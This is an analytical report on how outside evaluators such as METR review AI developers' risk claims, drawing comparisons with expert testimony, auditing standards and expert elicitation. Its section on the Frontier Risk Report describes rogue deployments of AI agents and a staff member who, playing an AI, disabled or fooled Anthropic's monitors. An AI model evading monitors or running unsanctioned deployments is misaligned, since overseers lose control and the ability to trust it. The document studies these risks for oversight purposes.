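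METR had a harder case in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of it causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was therefore very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software.

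METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why this was poor evidence. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have picked it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. Anthropic also told them that the survey was one of its main ways of deciding whether the model had reached a dangerous level, and headed the key question with a phrase about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought that both could nudge people towards low answers. It also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because software developers in its own trials often misjudged it.

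Five of the 16 gave more worrying answers at first. Three thought it likely that Opus 4.6 could become such a replacement, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five. METR thought this might have made them feel some pressure to revise their answers, though the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure. In March METR wrote that all five had changed their minds, but by May it had learned from Anthropic that one never directly answered the question. METR had presumably taken the earlier version from Anthropic too, and a reviewer who sees only summaries can easily repeat such a mistake.

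METR also had a more basic objection to Anthropic's argument. Even if AI could not automate research completely, it might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. That could still speed up AI progress enormously, and the argument did not rule it out.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it "would likely disagree" if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in the relevant fields, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating any of those fields in months of public use.

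METR's verdict on the report's evidence is a conditional judgement, because METR took Anthropic's account as given and considered what followed from it. Its verdict on the risk is an overall judgement. If METR had published only the overall judgement, readers might have concluded that a survey of 16 employees is an acceptable way to rule out a catastrophe, and Anthropic would have had less reason to improve the survey. Readers who saw only the conditional judgement might have thought Opus 4.6 was dangerous, which METR did not believe.

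Readers who have both verdicts can also work out what to expect for the next model. If Anthropic made the same argument about a model that nobody outside the company had used, there would be no months of uneventful public use to rely on, so METR's conditional verdict would be the relevant one. METR warned that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

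The ratings alone give a milder impression than this. The table counts the claims in each review and those METR marked down for significant problems (a rating it called "non-critical" in October 2025). The March and May figures come from the reviews of the revised reports.

| METR's review | Claims rated | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Marked down for rigour | Marked down for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
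| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| May 2026, automated research | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

METR agreed with four of the five claims in May and called none of its objections critical, even though it thought the argument inadequate. This is because METR calls an issue critical only if it threatens the conclusion, and outside evidence had already secured the conclusion. METR said that without that evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply enough of it. It would be clearer to grade each issue by the damage it does to the developer's own argument, and to consider outside evidence only in the agreement rating.

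### A review with a narrow remit

Sometimes a developer wants advice on its methods rather than a verdict. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further, it asked METR and other outsiders to review some of its safety experiments. In these experiments, OpenAI tried to train the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking, as an attacker might, to see whether it would reach the "High" capability level in the company's safety policy. According to METR, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this kind of assessment a "methodology review" in its report on third-party assessments. The reviewer examines how the developer did the work and does not run a full assessment of its own.

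OpenAI required the reviewers' recommendations to concern additional tests or ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, to bear on catastrophic risk, and to be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR counted eight, probably because it considered one only partly addressed.

OpenAI was asked for clear criteria for calling a model's capability "High". It replied that it made such decisions by weighing everything together, and later said that it did have thresholds for biology and chemistry, fixed in advance, which it would not share. Even if it had shared them, METR's remit would still have been to say whether the criteria were clear, not whether they were right. OpenAI also did not ask METR whether it should release the model's weights, or what might happen if someone with more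 resources, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model heavily and published the result.

The review was still useful. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the remaining one, ProtocolQA, could decide whether a model counted as "High". METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. But METR expressed no view on whether the release was safe, and someone who hears only that METR reviewed the experiments and OpenAI adopted most of its suggestions could easily assume METR thought it was safe.

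### When the evaluator sets the question

METR had much more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. It studied "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote each company a private report and then a public one covering all four.

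METR organised its findings around the agents' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one that could survive serious attempts to shut it down, though METR expected this to change substantially in the following months.

Some of the evidence came from the METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. Playing the part of an AI model, the employee disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR noted that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent usually has to plan in text that a monitor can read, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

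METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report* at about the same time as its March review, in which it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low. The two findings are compatible, because a small rogue deployment would probably not cause a catastrophe. But they leave rather different impressions, partly because METR was responding to Anthropic's claim in the March review, whereas in the *Frontier Risk Report* it could choose to ask how far a rogue agent might get.

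The wider access did not make METR fully independent. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers learn little about whose safeguards were weakest. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. Leaving out any one such claim is reasonable, but readers cannot tell how many METR left out or whether they would have mattered together.

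### Two reviews of one risk report

In autumn 2026 METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), with very different access for each. One is a long section on misalignment, in which Anthropic claims, for example, that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight", so it is mainly an opinion on Anthropic's reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

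On 5 November METR published a review of the section on automated research, this time after an investigation inside Anthropic. The company had set itself a threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR had 11 weeks to examine the claim, using internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with researchers.

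In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a separate assessment of the situation in October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess, 80,000 Hours reports, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

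METR would probably have struggled to find this without the internal data. The evidence included scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three better than any the public had seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. The October and November reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them is not a fair test of what access adds. But a reviewer working from the August report alone would have had much less reason to doubt what Anthropic said about its threshold.

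According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore did not see most of what changed METR's mind. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

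McCandlish's argument is serious, since a report on a dangerous acceleration should not help spread it. But the redactions meant that METR could make an overall judgement while its readers could make only a conditional one, on the assumption that METR had interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. That assumption is significant because METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and its staff did not all agree. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between her view and METR's more cautious "plausible".

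### Is a review just an endorsement?

A sceptic could say that the developer controls too much of this process for the result to mean anything. The developer chooses the question, supplies most of the evidence and sometimes influences the wording, and then the public hears that independent experts agree with it. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In each review, METR accepted that the risk was low. Such statements are useful to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in November.

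Each part of the objection has some support. OpenAI decided what METR could recommend about gpt-oss, and later had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper. Anthropic had the right to veto the reviews of March, May and 20 October 2026 altogether. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked a review could withhold both next time.

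Five agreements out of five might mean that the risk really was low each time, or that METR would have agreed anyway. The best evidence against the second explanation is the review METR published in May, which said that Anthropic's argument did not support its conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed that review and did not. The November finding about the threshold was also unwelcome, at least on its face. Both suggest that METR will contradict a developer in public, but they don't show that it would have found a serious problem the developer had failed to mention. That depends much more on METR's access than on its willingness to disagree.

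METR and the developers have tried several safeguards, of which the redaction statement is the most developed. For the October 2025 review, METR saw the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report. It assessed whether the company had marked its cuts, given fair reasons for them, and balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the cuts removed anything that mattered to METR's disagreements. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between two of its models. By November 2026 METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. These disclosures help readers tell a weak argument from one whose best evidence was removed, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence themselves.

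The veto was also less powerful than it sounds, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the March and May reports while the work was under way, so people could have asked why if a review had not appeared. The weakness of the *Frontier Risk Report* was that any company could leave quietly, although none could block publication. An arrangement with neither a veto nor a secret exit would be better than both, and Anthropic has moved some way towards it. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the company announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same internal access as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

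Notes on independence and scope are the easiest safeguard to add. METR opened its account of the gpt-oss review by saying that OpenAI had the right to approve it, and Jurkovic and colleagues put the limits of their review at the top. These notes help people who read the review itself, but other people's summaries tend to omit them. For example, the summary that described the 20 October review as affirming that the risk was low mentioned METR's doubts about the methodology, but not that the reviewers had worked from Anthropic's report alone. METR's wording in May, "if we had to solely rely on the evidence presented by Anthropic", is harder for a company to quote as praise because it makes the condition part of the verdict.

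## How do courts and auditors handle opinions given on assumed facts?

Courts have long accepted expert opinions based on assumed facts. Suppose a lorry has hit a car at a crossing, and the witnesses disagree about how fast the lorry was going. A lawyer can ask an engineer whether the driver could have stopped in time, assuming the lorry was doing 50 miles an hour on a wet road with sound brakes. Lawyers call this a hypothetical question. The engineer doesn't need to know the lorry's real speed, because the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury) decides that from the other evidence. If the jury decides the lorry was doing 30 miles an hour, the engineer's answer may be correct but no help in deciding the case.

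This division of labour is sensible because the engineer understands brakes and the jury has heard the witnesses. It works because someone is responsible for deciding afterwards whether the assumed facts were true. Nobody had that responsibility when METR took OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as given.

### Why American courts stopped requiring the form

Under Rule 705 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, experts may give their opinion and reasons without first stating the underlying facts, unless the judge orders otherwise. The other side can demand those facts in cross-examination. The drafting committee wrote the rule this way because critics had complained that hypothetical questions encouraged partisan bias, took too much time, and let lawyers sum up their case in the middle of the trial, according to its notes in *Federal Rules of Evidence*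 (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011). A lawyer can use a long hypothetical question to sum up the case because the lawyer chooses which facts go into it.

Rule 703 lets experts use information they received outside court, which many courts had not allowed. Experts could already rely on what they had seen for themselves, as a treating doctor does, or on what they learned at the trial, from a hypothetical question or by listening to testimony. The committee pointed out that doctors make life-and-death decisions using relatives' statements, nurses' reports and hospital records, and thought this should be good enough for a court. But if the information would not itself be admissible, it has to be of a kind that experts in the field would reasonably rely on. So the committee would not have allowed an "accidentologist" to work out the point of impact in a collision from what bystanders said.

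A developer's assurance could fall on either side of that line. It is a bit like a hospital record if it comes from an engineer who has just checked the training logs, but more like a bystander's account if it comes from someone who believes that the company doesn't do that sort of thing. Anthropic's first answer about pressure on its model's chain of thought may have been of the second kind.

The committee also considered whether Rule 705 was unfair to the opposing lawyer, who now had to bring out the facts behind an expert's opinion. It replied that the lawyer needed to bring out only the facts that damaged the opinion, and could learn about them before the trial through the disclosure rules. Since 1993, procedural rules have required experts to disclose the basis and reasons for their opinions in advance. American experts can leave their assumptions out of their opening testimony because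 the other side already has them. Evaluators can't justify leaving assumptions out of an AI evaluation in the same way, because its readers get no advance disclosure and can't cross-examine anybody.

*Opinion Based on Admitted Evidence ("Record Facts")* (2018), part of a textbook on evidence, explains that lawyers may still use the old form. Judges also have some control over what an expert assumes. An expert's testimony must rest on "sufficient facts or data", which according to the committee can include hypothetical facts if the evidence supports them. A judge should not exclude an expert merely for relying on a version of events that the judge disbelieves. However, the committee complained in 2021 that many courts wrongly left juries to decide whether an expert had enough facts, as Imwinkelried (2022) reports in *(Partial) Clarity*.

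### What English experts must disclose

English civil courts rely more on the expert's written report. *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998) require the report to give the substance of all material instructions, written or oral, on which the expert based it. A Ministry of Justice practice direction also requires experts to identify which facts they know for themselves and state any qualification to their opinion. If they later change their minds on anything material, they must tell all the parties without delay. They also sign a statement of truth, and can face proceedings for contempt of court if it is false and they did not honestly believe it.

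The most useful rule for AI evaluators is in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014), under which experts should give a separate opinion on each version of a material fact that the parties dispute. They should not say which version they favour unless their expertise leads them to think one is less probable, in which case they may say so and give reasons. Even an expert whom both sides hired jointly may need to give several sets of opinions, because "It is for the court to determine the facts."

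In the lorry case, the engineer might report that the driver could not have stopped from 50 miles an hour but could have from 30. The court can then use the engineer's opinion whichever speed it settles on. In probability notation, the expert supplies both P(H|A) and P(H|not A), and the court only has to decide whether A is true.

Under the English rule, METR would have had to include a second verdict in its report on Codex-Max, covering the case where, for example, training had taught the model to hide its reasoning. METR might not have been able to quantify the risk in that case, but even a rough answer, such as "we would still think the risk low" or "we could no longer tell", would have shown readers how much the original verdict depended on OpenAI's assurances.

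### What an auditor vouches for

Auditors have standardised what an opinion covers more than courts have. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has separate standards for different kinds of work, and each one specifies what the auditor may claim at the end.

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance about things other than past accounts, such as a company's sustainability report. For "reasonable assurance", auditors must do enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and they state their conclusion positively, for example that the report is free of material misstatement. For "limited assurance", they do less work, perhaps checking fewer items and relying more on asking staff. They state only whether anything has come to their attention that makes them believe the report is materially misstated, and they must warn readers that this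 level of assurance is substantially lower.

The negative wording can sound more reassuring than it is, because its value depends on how hard the auditor looked. METR's statement that it had noticed no substantial inconsistencies in its one interview with an Anthropic employee has the same weakness.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor carries out checks agreed with the client and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. For example, an auditor asked to compare 50 invoices with the delivery notes might report only that three did not match. Under IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), findings must be factual results that someone else could objectively verify. The client must acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose, and readers draw their own conclusions. An AI evaluator could work this way by publishing a model's test scores and an exact account of the tests,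 without a verdict on safety.

The report on a projection is the format closest to a conditional judgement. ISAE 3400, in IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022), distinguishes projections from forecasts. A company's managers base a forecast on what they expect to happen, while a projection includes hypothetical assumptions about things that may well not happen. For example, a start-up might project its profits assuming that it wins a large contract.

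Auditors need evidence for the managers' expectations, but not for the hypothetical assumptions. They need only be satisfied that those assumptions fit the projection's purpose and that there is no reason to think them clearly unrealistic. They must still check that the projection includes the consequences of the assumptions. If the company assumes that sales will outgrow its factory, for example, the projection has to include the cost of a bigger factory or some other way of meeting the demand.

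AI evaluators could copy this check. An evaluator who assumes that a future model can do a month's work unaided should not also assume, without a reason, that staff will still read everything it writes.

In the report on the start-up, the auditor would state that, "assuming that" the company wins the contract, nothing had come to their attention to suggest that the other assumptions were an unreasonable basis for the projection. The auditor would also give a positive opinion that the company had prepared the figures properly from its assumptions, and would warn that the real results will probably differ even if the company wins the contract, because other expected events may not happen.

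| Format | What the auditor vouches for | What readers must judge for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The information is free of material misstatement, measured against stated criteria | Whether those criteria cover what they care about |
| Limited assurance | Limited work turned up nothing to suggest a material misstatement | Whether more work would have found one |
| Agreed-upon procedures | These checks gave these results | Whether they were the right checks, and what the results mean |
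| Report on a projection | The figures follow from the assumptions, and nothing suggests that the other assumptions are unreasonable given the hypothetical ones | Whether the hypothetical events will happen |

Some conditional figures are too easy to misread for general release. The PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, says in its standard *AT Section 301* that only named parties negotiating directly with the company should use a partial set of projected figures. Those parties can ask about what is missing, which people who see a single time horizon in a news story usually can't do.

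### Who answers for an assumption

In court, the lawyers choose what the expert should assume, although under the English guidance both sides should try to agree on assumptions for a shared expert. The company's managers choose the assumptions for a projection, and they must accept responsibility for the figures in writing and confirm that they have disclosed every significant assumption.

With METR's assurance checklist, the evaluator chooses instead, which is probably better when the developer might prefer not to mention something. ISAE 3000 has an equivalent of the checklist's catch-all items. It requires auditors to ask for a written statement that the company has given them all the relevant information it knows of.

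How much proof an assumption needs depends on what kind of assumption it is. In court, a party relying on an assumed fact normally has to prove it. Auditors can leave a hypothetical future event unproved, but they have to treat facts about the present more strictly. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who receives a written assurance on a material point must compare it with the other evidence and consider whether the people giving it are likely to be well informed. The second check is meant to catch honest mistakes like Anthropic's. If auditors can't get enough evidence, they must qualify their conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

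By this standard, several of the things METR took on trust about Codex-Max were matters of fact rather than hypothetical assumptions. Whether OpenAI had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, for example, was a fact about the past that people at OpenAI could investigate. An auditor who could not examine the evidence would probably have had to give a qualified conclusion or none. METR's caveats served much the same purpose as a qualified conclusion, but METR could decide how prominent to make them.

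An expert or auditor can object to an assumption, but the auditing standards set a high threshold for refusing one. Under ISAE 3400, auditors must decline or withdraw from an engagement only when the assumptions are "clearly unrealistic" or the projection would be inappropriate for its intended use. Under ISRS 4400, they must refuse if they know of facts suggesting that the agreed procedures are wrong for the purpose. An auditor could think a start-up had a one-in-five chance of winning the contract its projection assumes and still sign the report.

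The English rule seems a better model for AI evaluators, because it lets experts say that an assumption is merely less probable than the alternative, provided they have the expertise to judge. METR knows a good deal about whether models can hide their reasoning, so it should tell readers if a developer's claim about this looks doubtful. It has much less basis for an opinion about what happened in a particular training run.

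If an assumption turns out to be false, the opinion no longer applies, though it has not been refuted. An English court can then turn to the expert's opinion on the other version of the facts. Under ISAE 3000, auditors must respond if they learn after signing of something that might have changed their report, but they have no duty to look for such information. This rule may be adequate for a sustainability report about last year, but it is less adequate for an AI system whose developer may change the model or its safeguards a week after the evaluation.

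### Assurance levels for AI developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues adapted graded assurance to frontier AI with four audit levels called AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for every frontier developer. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine the whole organisation rather than one system. The upper two levels were not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

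These levels measure something different from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which mainly describe what an evaluator can do with the model. A developer could let an evaluator inspect a model's internal states and still mislead the evaluator about how staff use the model inside the company.

The AI levels also differ from the accountants' levels. Accountants giving limited assurance do less work than those giving reasonable assurance, but they still have to be sceptical, and their standard covers deliberate misstatements as well as mistakes. The lowest AI level is probably weaker than limited assurance, because auditors at that level take so much on trust.

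The proposal from Brundage and colleagues handles change better than ordinary auditing. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things, such as governance and safety culture, in depth, and do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes daily, so a finding could lapse soon after one of its assumptions failed.

### What AI evaluation lacks

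An accountant can accept work under ISAE 3000 only if there are suitable criteria to judge by and the intended readers will be able to see them. AI evaluations often meet neither condition. OpenAI would not share its biology and chemistry thresholds with the reviewers of gpt-oss-120b, so no accountant could have given the public an assurance report on whether the model fell below them. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Without such standards, an auditor can check whether a company has kept its promises but has no agreed way to tell whether those promises were good enough.

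Courts can also force people to hand over information. An English judge can order a party to disclose information that the other side can't reasonably get, along with the tests and assumptions behind it. Experts can ask the court for directions if they haven't received what they need. Auditors have leverage because a company that must have its accounts audited has a serious problem if its auditor resigns. An AI developer can usually release its model even if its evaluator quits, though the Illinois audit law may change that somewhat.

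AI evaluators also face weaker penalties for getting things wrong than expert witnesses and auditors do. If an expert witness breaks the rules, a court can make the party that hired the expert pay costs, or bar it from using the evidence. Clients can sue negligent auditors, and regulators can discipline them. An AI evaluator mostly risks its reputation, and METR has described no special penalty for a developer that answers its checklist carelessly.

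Brundage and colleagues propose a new body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They also want some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. This protection is in slight tension with the oversight, but both seem necessary, since few people would take on this work if an honest mistake could ruin them.

Neither courts nor auditors have solved the problem of experts who depend on the people who hire them. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that AI companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* let judges appoint their own experts, because the drafters worried about parties shopping for experts and about "the venality of some experts". Judges had seldom done this, but the drafters thought the possibility alone would have a sobering effect on the experts hired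 by the parties. A regulator with the power to send in its own evaluator might have a similar effect on AI developers, even if it rarely used that power.

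## How are experts asked for conditional probabilities?

Under the English rule, an expert gives a separate opinion on each version of a disputed fact. Researchers who study AI risk ask experts to do much the same with probabilities. They might ask how likely a very damaging cyberattack is if AI models reach a certain level of skill, and how likely it is if they don't. The "if" part of each question is called its antecedent. Structured procedures for getting such estimates from several experts and combining them are called expert elicitation.

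### Four ways to ask

A question with a single condition might read: "Suppose this hacking task is the hardest that an AI model can solve. How likely is someone using the model to succeed in developing malware?" Murray and colleagues asked two panels of cybersecurity experts something like this in a study published in 2025. They used five tasks of increasing difficulty and told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without a model. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that both panels gave higher estimates for harder tasks, as they should have. But the panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, which is a lot for answers to the same questions.

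Researchers can ask experts two questions, one assuming that a condition is met and one assuming that it isn't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give an example from the pandemic in *Reciprocal Scoring*: how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government makes people wear masks for at least three months, and how many if it doesn't?

Researchers sometimes ask experts for a range under a scenario. In 2019 Bamber and colleagues published estimates from 22 specialists of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. One question was, in effect, "If warming reaches 5°C and then levels off, how much will Greenland's ice have added to sea levels by 2100?" For each scenario and date, the specialists gave a low, a middle and a high value. They thought the true figure had a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

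The most elaborate format is a tree, in which each question assumes an answer to the one before. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives an example that starts with whether AI will do well on a hard programming test by 2030. The chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI does well on the test and 10% if it doesn't. The tree ends with the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, which ranges from 1% to 20% depending on the earlier answers. Trees quickly become hard work, because four yes-or-no events produce 16 combinations.

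### Writing the antecedent

Experts are answering the same question only if they would agree on whether the condition had been met. With "major progress in interpretability by 2030", two people could look at the same research on the inner workings of AI models and disagree about whether the progress was major. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how question writers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) turned vague suggestions into usable questions. For each draft, they considered how it might come out "yes" or "no" for the wrong reasons and how much effort the question would take to understand.

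One of the finished questions is about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life. The answer is "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several similar things, such as stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. This is much clearer than "AI disempowers people", but a forecaster has to keep half a dozen thresholds in mind.

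Dates need the same care. As printed, the first mask question is about deaths in 2021 if the government requires masks during 2020, and the second is about deaths in 2020 if it does not require them during 2021. This is presumably a slip, but subtracting one answer from the other would compare deaths in two different years.

The condition stated in a question can imply a second one that is easy to miss. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is bad, so "if the government requires masks" also suggests "if the pandemic is bad". A forecaster could therefore expect more deaths with a mask rule than without one and still believe that masks save lives. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by telling forecasters to suppose that the government brings in the policy immediately and that everything else stays the same at first.

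With that instruction, forecasters say what the event would cause, rather than what they would conclude from hearing that it had happened. Someone choosing a safeguard needs to know what it would cause. A developer might adopt a safeguard only after seeing something alarming, and without the instruction, the safeguard would then look dangerous. Someone looking for warning signs needs to know what forecasters would conclude from hearing of the event.

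Experts in one Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study thought human extinction more likely if AI systems had shut many people out of voting or banking. A reader of FRI's summary asked why, since a scare like that might prompt governments to act. FRI staff replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the experts might not have expected such an event to provoke much of a response. In another FRI study, with many of the same people, participants worried about AI thought the risk would be lower if AI systems had already killed large numbers of people or done great damage, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

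An antecedent also must not overlap with the outcome. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post on drawing out experts' reasoning, rules out any antecedent that includes the outcome, such as "AI causes human extinction and something else happens too". Such an antecedent would look extremely informative but provide no information.

A carefully prepared question can still leave part of its condition unstated. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked experts how AI would change the cost of ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. They told the experts in a briefing that 30% of victims paid, and that those who did paid $550,000. One question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz put this question to panels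 of language models, four of the five members of each panel started from about $165,000, the average over all victims. Stating the condition explicitly brought most of their answers close to the experts'.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers rarely rely on one expert. The RAND Corporation developed Delphi, the oldest of the standard group procedures, in the 1950s. Every expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then sends round an anonymous summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree, and why the outliers think as they do. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to sway the group. The main drawback is that Delphi is slow. Lorenz and Fritz report that three rounds typically take three to four months.

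The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with a proper discussion in the middle. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out how it works:

1. Each expert investigates the questions, asks about anything unclear, and privately gives a first set of estimates.
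2. The experts see how their answers compare and discuss them with a facilitator. They share evidence, challenge each other's reasoning and sort out different readings of the question, but do not try to reach a consensus.
3. Each expert privately gives a final estimate.
4. An analyst combines the final estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

For a probability, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. The order matters because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For a quantity, experts also say how confident they are that their range contains the true value. If someone says 70% for ten similar questions, about seven of the ranges should contain the true value. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background data until the discussion, because experts can anchor on any number they see, even an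 irrelevant one.

Experiments support the general approach. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found that a group's combined answers were almost always better than those of its individual members, and that discussion improved both. They studied judgements about natural resource management, where researchers can look up the right answers afterwards.

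AI risk researchers have adopted the IDEA method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it to estimate how AI models of different abilities would change each part of a risk scenario. Barrett and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts give two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the assumed AI model became more capable. A more capable model is probably less like anything the experts have seen.

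Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser mixes the real questions with test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high values, defined as in the ice-sheet study. Over 20 test questions, the true answer should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. If it falls outside eight times, the expert is overconfident and will probably get a weight of zero. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true answer by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the score for narrowness.

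Weighting experts by their test results avoids relying on reputation, which is a poor guide. Hemming and colleagues cite research showing that nobody could tell in advance which conservation experts would be reliable. But weighting may not change much in practice. In the ice-sheet study, the weighted and unweighted middle estimates for 2050 under high warming were about the same.

For AI risk, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. Experts who predicted last year's cyberattacks well may also predict next year's well. It is much less clear how well they would predict an attack by a model that doesn't exist yet, and there are no past AI takeovers to test them on.

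### How FRI built its trees

FRI tried out trees on AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. FRI had found the experts through referrals, and 13 of them put the chance of AI causing human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100 above 10%.

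Each interview took about an hour. After giving an overall estimate of the risk, the expert suggested events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The expert picked the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new estimate of the risk supposing it had happened. The expert then did the same for two later dates, so that the tree followed a path of increasing risk. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

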